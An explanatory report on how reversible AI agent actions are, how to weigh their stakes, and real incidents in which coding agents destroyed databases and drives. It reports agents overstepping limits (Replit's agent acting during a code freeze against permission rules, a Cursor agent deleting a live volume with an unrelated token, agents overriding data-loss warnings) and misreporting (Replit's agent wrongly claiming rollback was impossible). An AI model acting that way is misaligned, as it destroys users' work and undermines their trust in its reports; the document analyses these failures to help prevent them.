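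Online storage can have a similar recovery window. With versioning on, deleting a file typically hides the current version and keeps the older ones. With soft deletion, the file stays in a trash area for a fixed number of days. Either feature helps only if it was on before the deletion. An agent can also end the window early, for example by emptying the trash to free up space.

How long a payment can be reversed depends on the method. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by card, the supplier can refund the card, and if it won't, the cardholder may be able to dispute the charge with the bank. With a wire transfer, the sender can usually cancel only until the bank sends the money. After that, getting it back generally depends on the recipient's cooperation. So a wire scheduled for tomorrow is easy to stop today, and an agent that chooses "send now" instead of "send tomorrow" gets the money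 there a day sooner but gives up that chance to cancel.

### When other people write

An undo can destroy good work when someone else has built on the result. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with private text files. An agent's tool edited a file, the test program kept a copy of the original, and in some cases a second writer changed the file afterwards. They tested every combination of four file versions, four scenarios and three recovery methods, for a total of 48 observations. The file versions differed in whether they used plain or international characters and in which of two line-ending conventions they followed.

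The simplest recovery method restored the saved copy. A more cautious one restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, then tries to remove only the agent's changes.

If nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, all three methods restored the original exactly. If a second writer had changed a different paragraph, putting the saved copy back erased that paragraph's new text in all four versions of the file. The cautious method left the file alone, which kept both the colleague's work and the agent's mistake. The merge removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge also stopped without changing anything. In the fourth scenario, the program couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld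 the agent's edit.

Putting the copy back was a success by the planners' definition because it returned the file to its earlier state byte for byte, but nobody wanted that state any more. An agent that checks its undo by comparing the file with the original would report success.

The same problem appeared in databases and in Git. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, and a full repeat of the 32 observations gave identical results. In one scenario, a tool created a table in SQLite, someone else added a row, and the undo dropped the table. This returned the database to its exact starting state but deleted the other person's row. In another, the agent made a commit, a colleague made a second one, and the undo removed the latest commit from the branch. That was the colleague's commit, so the agent's remained, although the colleague's file was still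 on disk. Checking whether the branch had moved prevented this, but left the agent's commit for someone to deal with.

Narrower undos worked better. To undo an update to one database row, the researchers saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked even when someone had since changed another row. If someone had changed the same row, the undo matched nothing and left the newer value in place.

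Undoing a Git commit can lose information even when no later work is involved. After an ordinary commit, a soft reset, which moves the branch back and leaves the files alone, restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, which combines two branches, the same reset restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. If a developer then commits, Git records the combined work as an ordinary change with no link to the second branch, and a later merge of that branch may run into the same changes again. Waghmare and Sufi had classed committing as R1, restorable, but that label doesn't hold for commits that complete a merge.

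The researchers chose these scenarios to probe particular weak points, and the writers took turns rather than working simultaneously. The results therefore show that such losses happen, and how, but not how often. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) looked at overlapping edits in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, a file write sent through the shell overwrote another writer's edit. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated read of the file. But in all 99 valid runs with real models, the agent preserved the other edit by rereading the file or appending to it. The models' behavior protected the edit in those runs, and the software would not have stopped a model that behaved differently.

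A deployment puts a new version of a program into use, often together with a data migration, which changes how the database stores its records. It can be hard to undo because the migration changes existing records and users add new ones afterward. Suppose the new version merges separate columns for first and last names into one. Returning to the old code may take a single command, but that code looks for two columns and the database now has one. Splitting the names again would require guessing whether the "Ann" in "Mary Ann Lee" belongs to the first name or the last. Restoring the database from before the deployment would bring back both columns but erase the records of every customer who has signed up since.

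A small experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026) shows that a copy of the code can leave out data a task depends on. The researchers stopped a coding agent partway through a task whose progress was stored in a database outside the project folder, then started new agents from different saved points. With only the saved code changes, none of five runs succeeded, the same as with a fresh start. With a snapshot of the whole machine, four of five did. Git had not recorded the database, which the final check required.

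### Once outsiders have seen

Some email services let users undo a send by holding the message back for a few seconds. Once the message has left, recall generally works only within one organisation's mail system. An agent that sends a price list to the wrong colleague may therefore be able to recall it, but it almost certainly can't if it sends the same list to a competitor.

Ordinary Git commands can turn a private mistake into a disclosure. Suppose an agent commits a file that contains a password. While the commit is only on the user's machine, the agent can undo it with a reset before anyone else sees it. After a push to a public server, deleting the file in the next commit doesn't help, because anyone who copies the project downloads its entire history, including every earlier version of every file. Git's documentation describes how to rewrite the history to remove a file completely,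 but anyone who has built on the old commits then has to move their work onto the new ones, and copies that strangers have already made don't change. The owner can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but couldn't do the same for customers' medical details.

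## How are the stakes of an action graded?

An agent that knows whether it can undo an action still has to estimate the stakes, meaning how much harm the action would do if it were a mistake.

### Recovery cost, blast radius and magnitude

Recovery cost is the time and money needed to get back to an acceptable state after a wrong action, plus any work lost. Blast radius is the number of people, systems or records the action would affect. Transaction magnitude is the amount of money or goods that a single action moves.

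An agent can't tell any of these from a tool's name. A payment tool that sends $20 will send $20,000 if the agent adds three zeros. A database tool that deletes one customer's record will delete a million if the agent leaves out the clause specifying the customer. An action can also score high on one measure and low on another.

| Wrong action | Magnitude | Blast radius | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
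| Paying a regular supplier's $20,000 invoice twice | $20,000 | One supplier | An email, then a credit against the next invoice |
| Sending a $20 gift card to a stranger | $20 | One person | $20, which is gone |
| Deleting a million customer records an hour after a tested snapshot | None | A million customers | Perhaps an afternoon's work, plus the last hour's changes |
| Deleting the only copy of one customer's signed contract | None | One customer | Possibly a lawsuit |

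Small actions can also add up. Suppose a company tells its agent to ask before any payment over $100, and the agent issues 1,000 refunds of $20 in one day. It never has to ask, but if it misread the refund policy, the mistake has cost up to $20,000.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when one such feature of a situation changes. The researchers took 157 recorded agent tasks in which harm arose by accident, cut each one off just before a risky step, and rewrote one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, a message might go to all employees instead of one recipient, or damage to a file that someone could restore might become a public leak. Twenty models then wrote the next step, and a panel of model judges labelled it safe or unsafe. Unsafe steps were particularly common when the researchers changed the scale of an action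 or removed a human review before it took effect. Removing the review turned 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe. Models may find it easier to recognise a dangerous kind of action than a dangerous number of recipients.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) combines the measures in a formula adapted from the way banks estimate losses on loans:

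$$EH \approx PHA \times SGH \times BR.$$

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity if it happens, times the blast radius. Severity is the magnitude multiplied by $(1 - \psi)$, where $\psi$ is the chance that somebody notices in time multiplied by the chance that they can then reverse the harm. If an agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account, there is an 80% chance that someone notices in time, and the bank recovers the money in 75% of such cases, then $\psi$ is 0.6 and the severity is $8,000. If nobody checks the account until the recall period has ended, $\psi$ is zero and the severity is the full $20,000, even though the payment was reversible in principle.

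### When stopping to ask pays

Acting at once has the expected loss that Zhang and colleagues calculate, the chance of error $p$ times the consequence, here written as a dollar loss $L$. Let $c$ now be the cost of interrupting the user, including any delay. If the user always catches the mistake, asking costs only $c$, so it pays when

$$pL > c.$$

Users don't always catch the mistake. If they catch only a fraction $d$ of errors, an agent that asks pays $c$ and still faces an expected loss of $p(1-d)L$. Asking is cheaper when $c + p(1-d)L < pL$, which simplifies to

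$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a measured value for $d$. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers protecting their own data might do better.

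Suppose an agent wants to delete a build folder and a customer table that has no backup. The build folder holds files that a program generates from source code, and rebuilding it would take ten minutes, worth about $10. Reconstructing the table from old invoices and emails would cost perhaps $50,000. The agent is 95% sure it is right in both cases, and asking the user first would take about $2 of their time.

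| | Build folder | Customer table |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from acting at once, $pL$ | $0.50 | $2,500 |
| Value of asking a user who catches 13.6% of errors, $pdL$ | $0.07 | $340 |
| Cost of asking, $c$ | $2 | $2 |
| Better choice | Delete | Ask |

With a user this inattentive, asking about the build folder would not be worthwhile, however unsure the agent was. Asking about the table is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 3,400. The cost of a question can also change. If the agent is working overnight and a question would stop it until morning, at a cost of $300, asking about the table is only just worthwhile.

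The rule also applies to the refunds. With a 5% chance of error, one $20 refund has an expected loss of $1, so a $2 question about it isn't worth asking. Asking once about the whole batch also costs $2 but protects against an expected loss of $1,000, so the agent should ask about the policy before the first refund.

An agent can ask for more than a yes or no. For example, it can ask "Do you mean `customers_old` or `customers_2019`?" to find out which table to delete. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how well its best action would turn out now, and how well its best action would turn out after each possible answer. The value of the question is the average improvement over the possible answers, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden of asking. A question is therefore worth nothing if no answer could change the agent's action.

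They tested this on a guessing game with two versions, one worth 1 point for identifying an animal and the other worth 10 for identifying a patient's disease. With 0.01 points deducted per question, their method scored 14.14 across the two versions, against 11.49 for the best rule that kept asking until the model was confident enough. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method relies on the model's stated probabilities, which may be less reliable in a company's systems than in a game with a fixed list of answers.

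Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, widen the choice to four options: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They score each option as

$$Q = p_{\text{success}} - \lambda\,c - \eta\,p_{\text{critical}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the interaction and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the chance that the agent makes an irreversible change without the required authorisation. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are fixed, so the score penalises an unauthorised $20 payment as heavily as an unauthorised $20,000 one. An agent that handles both would need a penalty that grows with the amount.

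### What waiting is worth

So far the rule treats irreversibility as increasing the loss. But when a decision can wait, acting irreversibly also gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. Economists studied this in the 1970s, in work on whether to develop wild land. The main papers are *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Henry (1974). *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the argument in two periods, with a planner who can develop land now or later, can't reverse the development, and will know more about its benefits in the second period. The option value is the gain from being able to learn before deciding if the planner leaves the land alone for now.

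Their partly hypothetical example is a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Researchers might use the plant to breed a cheaper crop. The expected future benefit is $3.11 billion from developing the tract and $0.76 billion from preserving it. Even so, they calculate an option value of $0.33 billion, so developing now makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. The result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk.

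The same reasoning applies to `customers_old`. Suppose storing the table costs $10 a week, and the company would otherwise keep it for another 51 weeks. There is a 10% chance that somebody needs it, in which case losing it would cost $4,000. The accountants close the books next week, and by then everyone will know whether the table is needed.

- Deleting the table now saves $510 and carries an expected loss of $400, for a net gain of $110.
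- Waiting a week and deleting the table only if nobody needs it saves $500 with a probability of 90%, for a net gain of $450.

If the agent compared deleting now with never deleting, it would delete, because $110 is better than nothing. But waiting a week is worth $450, which is $340 more than deleting now. If no news were expected, waiting would be worth only $100, so the option value is $350, which is more than the $10 saved by acting now.

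Now suppose a backup exists and someone can restore the table for $50. Deleting at once saves $10 this week, has a 90% chance of saving the other $500, and has a 10% chance of costing $50. Its expected value is $455, slightly better than waiting. The chance that somebody needs the table hasn't changed, but the agent can now delete it first and find out afterwards whether anyone needs it.

The OECD points out in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that waiting helps only if there is something to learn. If nobody will mention the table next week, deleting it now is $10 better than waiting.

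The losses from delay must also be small enough. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. Building the factory today is worth $300, while waiting to see the price is worth $386. If the factory cost less than $642, building today would be better, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the risk of a fall in price. Similarly, if the server's disk will fill up tonight and take the company's website down, waiting a week for the accountants may do more harm than good.

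### Scales in use

Most developers and researchers assign each action a grade rather than a dollar figure, and the grades reflect different ideas of what makes an action serious.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, grades misaligned behaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to." The examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the definition of level 3 and reports that 0.063% of simulated tasks were flagged at that level or above.

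Anthropic had a model rate harm from 0 to 10 in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses seven levels to grade the actions of agents that an attacker has tried to hijack, based on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected anyone else, and whether it gave someone new access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, so that a firm can list which classes of action each agent may take.

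| Scale | Low grade | Higher grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 0 to 4 | Overstating confidence in a result | 3: deleting cloud data without asking | 4: acting on a broader misaligned plan |
| Anthropic, 0 to 10 | 0: overwriting a scratch file | 7: deleting rows from a live database | 10: leaking a company's entire source code |
| Owiredu-Ashley, L0 to L6 | L2: a reversible action affecting only the user | L4: an effect on another party | L6: a chain of harmful actions that gets worse |
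| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, A1 to A12 | A1: reading records | A7: notifying a customer | A12: creating other agents |

OpenAI's scale measures how far an action departs from what the user would accept, more than how much harm it does. In one case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user had authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that one machine may have held unsaved work. The user would have had reason to object even if the machines had been empty.

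Anthropic uses two separate scales, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user asked for the action. This distinguishes harmful actions the user requested from those the agent chose by itself.

Owiredu-Ashley's scale grades an action by the type of effect, regardless of the amount. Giving an outsider access to one harmless document is L5, while permanently deleting every file the user owns is L3. That order may suit a security team worried about intruders, but it would be a poor guide for an agent cleaning up files that include the only copy of someone's work.

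### When the numbers are guesses

An agent rarely has good estimates of $p$ or $L$. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data on their frequency, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that attackers work to make past estimates useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists misjudged blast radius as a cause of honest mistakes, such as when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy. The agent then greatly underestimates the loss, and the formula does not correct the error.

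In clear cases, errors in the estimates don't matter much. If the agent's figures for the customer table were both ten times too high, asking would still be worth $3.40, more than the $2 it costs. Errors matter more for rare, very large losses. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $100. But if the true chance in the second case is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000, and few companies have enough experience to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000.

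*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a limit to the usual weighing of losses against benefits. Someone sets an unacceptable loss $H$ and a highest tolerable chance $\epsilon$ of exceeding it. If $H$ is $1 million and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the agent can't take an action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing over $1 million, however useful the action would be. The limit still depends on an estimate of a very small probability, but it stops a large everyday benefit from outweighing a possible catastrophe.

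Asking the user questions takes up their time and can also cause approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), researchers of human-machine interaction have long warned that frequent confirmations lead people to trust the machine too readily and to ignore its alarms. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% by August 2026.

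Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Stronger evidence comes from the controlled study, in which testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Needless questions cost more than the time they take, because they lower $d$. For the customer table, with an expected loss of $2,500, a question is worth $425 early in the session but only $125 after 50 trivial questions. Those 50 questions took $100 of the user's time, or $2 each, and removed $300 of protection, or $6 each. If the testers' behaviour is typical, each trivial question therefore costs $8 in a session where an important action is coming. *Proactive Service Agents* sets a budget for questions, which at least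 forces an agent to save some of the user's attention.

Anthropic responded by making a separate model the default reviewer of tool calls for most individual and team subscribers. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and is not subject to fatigue. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

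Defenders of graded scales can reply that an agent doesn't need exact figures. If the agent has a 5% chance of error, the user catches 13.6% of mistakes and asking costs $2, then asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $300. An agent that can sort losses into tens, hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of dollars will usually make the right choice. It needs a more careful estimate only when the loss is in the hundreds. The choice is the same whether the customer table is worth $30,000 or $80,000.

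Some evidence suggests that models can apply such grades consistently. Owiredu-Ashley had three models from different companies use his scale to grade 188 recorded runs, half of them harmless, from plain descriptions. Each model's grades exactly matched those of a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of runs. Agreement among the three models was 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This shows that the models understood the scale in the same way, but it can't show that the scale puts losses in the right order.

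A weakness of grades is that, unlike dollar amounts, they can't be added up. All three models graded every L6 chain of escalating actions as L4, because they based the grade on the worst single step instead of the whole sequence. Likewise, an agent could give the lowest grade to each of 1,000 $20 refunds in a day, while a running total would show that it had refunded $20,000.

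## What did agents misjudge when they destroyed real data?

Since mid-2025, agents have destroyed people's databases and files in several widely reported incidents. Most of the commands were ones developers run every day. The agents were usually wrong about the state of the system: which database a session was connected to, whether a folder existed, or where a path led. Published accounts of three cases from 2025 are detailed enough to follow step by step.

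### Replit and the live database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The app's database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's later account.

By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project also contained a file of standing instructions, which required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it.

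During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran `npm run db:push`. In messages that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It had assumed the push was safe because the database appeared empty, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*.

`npm run` starts a script stored in the project, and a script named `db:push` usually changes a database's structure to match the one the code describes. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for the database-tool company Prisma, explains that such push commands are for development databases and delete any data that no longer fits the new structure. If the database has no rows, no data is lost. The agent reasoned consistently, but from a false belief about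 the database's state. At the time, Replit gave an app one database for preview, testing and live use, so a command meant for a development copy changed the live data. Lemkin hadn't known that the database was shared either.

It's unclear why the queries came back empty. The Stack points out that Lemkin published screenshots but not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The agent may have looked in the wrong table. Or an earlier command may already have removed the rows, in which case the push did less damage than the agent later admitted to. Either way, an empty result from a database that should have held more than a thousand companies was a sign that something had gone wrong and a reason to stop.

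The agent could have seen the difference by running harmless checks, such as counting the rows in every table or comparing the address of the database it was using with the one the published app used. The count alone might have misled it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so finding rows in a table would not have proved that the real records were there. Looking up a company that Lemkin knew to be real would have been a better test.

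### "Rollback did not support database rollbacks"

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved point, could not restore a database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the agent had been wrong and the rollback had worked.

Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback reverses database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the company had backups and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The accounts agree that Lemkin got the data back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

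SaaStr calls the agent's claim a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so ignorance is the simpler explanation. Lemkin himself told the press that the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known the options. Without the documentation, the agent could have written "I don't know whether a rollback covers the database", and Lemkin would then have known to look it up.

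Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the deletion was R1 if the agent could start the rollback itself and R3 if only Lemkin could. The agent reported it as R4, a permanent loss. This kind of error can cause further damage, because a rollback on Replit also discards later changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week re-entering companies by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work.

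The claim also fits badly with the agent's earlier push. If no rollback existed, the push was far more dangerous, and the agent had more reason to ask first. It seems more likely that the agent had not considered recovery at all before the push and came up with an answer only when Lemkin asked for one.

Sources disagree about how much Lemkin lost. According to heise online, the software was a demo app and he lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr says he had spent 100 hours building before the deletion, so the figure probably measures the work at risk. SaaStr describes the records as live business data, while The Stack considers "production" a grand word for a quick test project. After the incident, Replit began separating development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the published app uses a production database, while the editor, where the agent works,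 continues to use a development one.

### Gemini CLI and the folder that wasn't there

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files a few days later to Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in the command line. He had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder, according to a WinBuzzer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The agent correctly pointed out that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It sensibly proposed creating a new folder and then moving the files there.

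The `mkdir` command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and moved the files to a destination that did not exist.

Moving a file is normally safe because the agent can move it back, but a move can destroy data when the destination folder doesn't exist. Suppose the agent moves `notes.txt` to `archive`. If `archive` is a folder, the file goes inside it. If nothing by that name exists, the command renames the file `archive`. When the agent then moves `budget.txt` to `archive`, the second file can replace the first. Whether the command asks before overwriting depends on its version and options. If it doesn't ask, twenty such moves leave one file, with the contents of whichever the agent moved last. The entry for 21 July 2025 in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes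 the same result, a series of moves that overwrote all but one file.

In the planners' terms, the folder's existence was a precondition for undoing the move but not for the move itself, since the command could run without it. Each command may also have reported success, because the operating system treats renaming a file as a success. Old versions of MySQL were misleading in the same way when they returned "Query OK" after a rollback.

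The agent could have found the problem with one command, by listing the parent folder after `mkdir` and looking for the new name. It could also have moved a single file and checked where it ended up before moving the rest.

The agent may have been unable to make that check. A Hacker News discussion of Gupta's write-up, copied on the site frontpage, quotes the agent's last message. In it, the agent guessed that `mkdir` had "failed silently" and explained that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. If that is accurate, the agent had sent files to a place it could not look at. In that case, it should have created the new folder inside the project or asked Gupta to confirm that the folder existed.

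The agent also described the files as being in "an unknown location", which implies that a search of the disk might find them, but overwritten files are usually gone. Gupta reported that attempts to reverse the moves failed, which makes overwriting more likely. The agent's only evidence when it wrote its message was an empty folder.

### Google Antigravity and the D: drive

On 27 November 2025, an agent in Antigravity, a development tool Google had released nine days earlier, deleted everything on a user's D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user only as Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. He knew a little web programming and was building an app to sort photos into folders by rating.

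While fixing a fault, he needed to restart the app's server, which meant first clearing its cache, the temporary files that a program can regenerate. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he asked the agent to do this. Antigravity was in Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without waiting for the user.

The agent had meant to delete a cache folder named `.vite` inside the project, according to a How-To Geek article in the AI Incident Database. The database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, `/q` skips the confirmation prompt, and `d:\` is the top of the drive. The deleted files do not go to the Recycle Bin.

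The agent's judgment was reasonable for the folder it meant to delete, but its command deleted a different one. Tassos had asked it to delete the cache, a cache is replaceable, and a mistaken deletion there would have wasted a few seconds.

Nobody outside Google has established how the path went wrong. Commenters in *Google Antigravity just deleted the contents of whole drive*, a Hacker News thread started by tamnd, blamed a folder name with a space in it. Their theory is plausible, because without quotation marks around the name, the command would have treated the part before the space as the whole path.

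A similar incident in Cursor, an AI code editor, is better documented because the user posted the exact command. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent was trying to remove one empty folder from the desktop. It was working in PowerShell, the newer of Windows' two command-line programs, and passed the deletion to the older one, `cmd`. The two programs interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, so a path that is correct in one can point to the top of the drive in the other. The user had to reinstall Windows. The agent had labelled the command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", and anyone who judged the action by that label would have approved it. Afterwards, the agent blamed the quotation marks and added that the move had been successful.

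Rereading such a command does not reliably catch the error, because the path the system receives can differ from the one the agent wrote. The agent has to check the received path, which it could do by running a harmless command, such as a folder listing, through the same two programs with the same quotation marks. If the path had become `d:\`, the listing would show a photographer's whole drive instead of a few generated cache files.

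Sometimes rereading the command would be enough to catch the error. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which Claude later found in the log: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory.

Attempts to recover Tassos's deleted files failed. Windows Central reported that they were gone forever, but The Register reported that he had already backed up most of them on another drive, which the command did not touch. Tassos accepted part of the blame for using Turbo mode, but argued that Google was also to blame for building a tool with no safeguard against an obviously dangerous command. Google said only that it was aware of the report and was investigating.

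### The same errors in 2026

Similar incidents continued in 2026, with more capable models. Several involved agents that took a live system for a test one.

In April an agent in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when a mismatch in login details stopped it. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored its backups in the same place, so one request deleted both. Railway later recovered the data.

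In July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Madden describes a case from late that month, without naming the model, in which a developer found every table in a live database empty ten minutes into an agent session. He connects it with the "shadow database" in older versions of Prisma, a scratch database that the software wipes without asking each time it plans a change. If somebody enters the live database's address in the field for the scratch one, a command meant only to plan a change erases real data. Madden offers this as an example of the danger, but his evidence is only that developers set up the scratch database by hand on that host, which makes the explanation possible but doesn't confirm it.

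In another of Madden's cases, an agent asked to change a single field deleted 87 tables. The project's settings file contained the address of the live database. Madden explains that when a warning about data loss blocks a command, the error message often includes the option that turns the warning off, and an agent trying to finish the command uses it. He concludes that the tools failed, not the agents. His company benefits from this conclusion because it sells a tool that leaves out the dangerous commands, though he acknowledges that earlier versions of Prisma recommended wiping the database. He is right that the software made no check. But the agent could also have read the address in the settings file before overriding the warning, and a person who failed to do so would deserve some blame.

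Other agents acted on the right kind of target in the wrong location. Also in July, GPT-5.6 deleted home directories after it redefined a variable, a name that stands for a value such as a folder's path. Once the value changes, the same command acts on a different path. The agent that cleared the wrong three virtual machines, described in OpenAI's safety report on the model, made a similar mistake.

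In September a deletion reached 48,000 files through a Windows directory junction. A junction looks like a folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer, so a command that deletes everything inside it can empty the other folder. An agent that only lists the files would see them as if they were stored in the place it intended to clear, so it also has to check whether any entry is a junction.

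### Where the credentials and backups were

According to the affected people's accounts, agents reached data they should not have touched in several ways. Replit's platform connected its agent to the live database by design. At PocketOS the agent found a token in a file. In the case of the 87 tables, the address was already in the project's settings. On Tassos's and Gupta's computers the agent needed no separate credential because it ran with the user's own access to the files. In each case the command went through, but the agent could not tell from that whether the data was live or whose it was.

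Recovery depended mostly on whether a copy existed somewhere the command could not reach. Replit kept its saved points apart from the app's database. Tassos had a second drive. In November an agent destroyed a law professor's notes, and the professor recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files after they change.

A backup stored with the original offers much less protection. Claude Code deleted developer Alexey Grigorev's Amazon-hosted database together with its snapshots, and he got the database back only because Amazon's support staff could still restore a copy. An agent that had checked only whether snapshots existed would have wrongly concluded that the deletion was safe. Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards.

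### What the reports can't settle

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which a similar command did no harm. They also come from people who publicized them. Lemkin was already posting daily about his experiment when the database disappeared, and Tassos put an 11-minute video of the damage online.

In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case, one commenter describes asking Claude to remove a single unused function. Claude deleted the entire file, noticed the mistake and restored the file with an undo command. Another commenter had given Claude a list of tasks, and it started on one that was already done, deleting the finished files before writing new ones. These errors resemble the famous ones, but neither person lost much, only because both had saved their work in version control. Minor losses like these rarely make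 the news, so reports of disasters probably understate how often agents misjudge a deletion and overstate the damage a typical misjudgment does.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Masad confirmed publicly that Replit's agent had deleted data from a production database. The evidence for the Antigravity case is Tassos's account, his video and the agent's messages. The AI Incident Database lists two news reports about it, but both trace back to Tassos, so they don't independently confirm what happened.

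An agent's explanation of its own behaviour deserves particular caution. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but panic is a common human excuse, and a language model that has to explain a disaster will produce the kind of explanation people usually give. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the agent to score the severity of its error, it answered 95 out of 100. That score fits a permanent loss better than one that a rollback repaired.

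Commenters on Gupta's case disagreed about whether such questions are useful. One view is that the model has no access to its earlier motives and will justify anything. A commenter suggested testing this by writing a false history in which the model did something strange, then asking it why and watching it supply a reason. The other view is that the model can at least reread the session record, which may include command output the user never saw. Both views can be right. In the December case, Claude found the stray `~/` by reading a log, and anyone can check that the command would have deleted a home directory, but no log could confirm that an agent panicked.

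For this reason, the classification below relies as far as possible on commands and results, and the third column gives the assumption that would have made each command sensible. The classification doesn't show how common each error is. Replit appears twice because the agent made one mistake before the deletion and a different one after it.

| Error | Case | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
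| Wrong place | Antigravity, November 2025 | The command would clear the project's cache | It reached the top of the D: drive |
| Wrong place | Claude Code, December 2025 | The command listed only project folders | The list included the home directory |
| Wrong place | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | The redefined variable was safe to use in a deletion | The deletion reached home directories |
| Wrong place | Windows junction, September 2026 | The files belonged to the folder being cleared | They were in another folder |
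| Wrong belief that an earlier step had worked | Gemini CLI, July 2025 | `mkdir` had created the new folder | There was no such folder |
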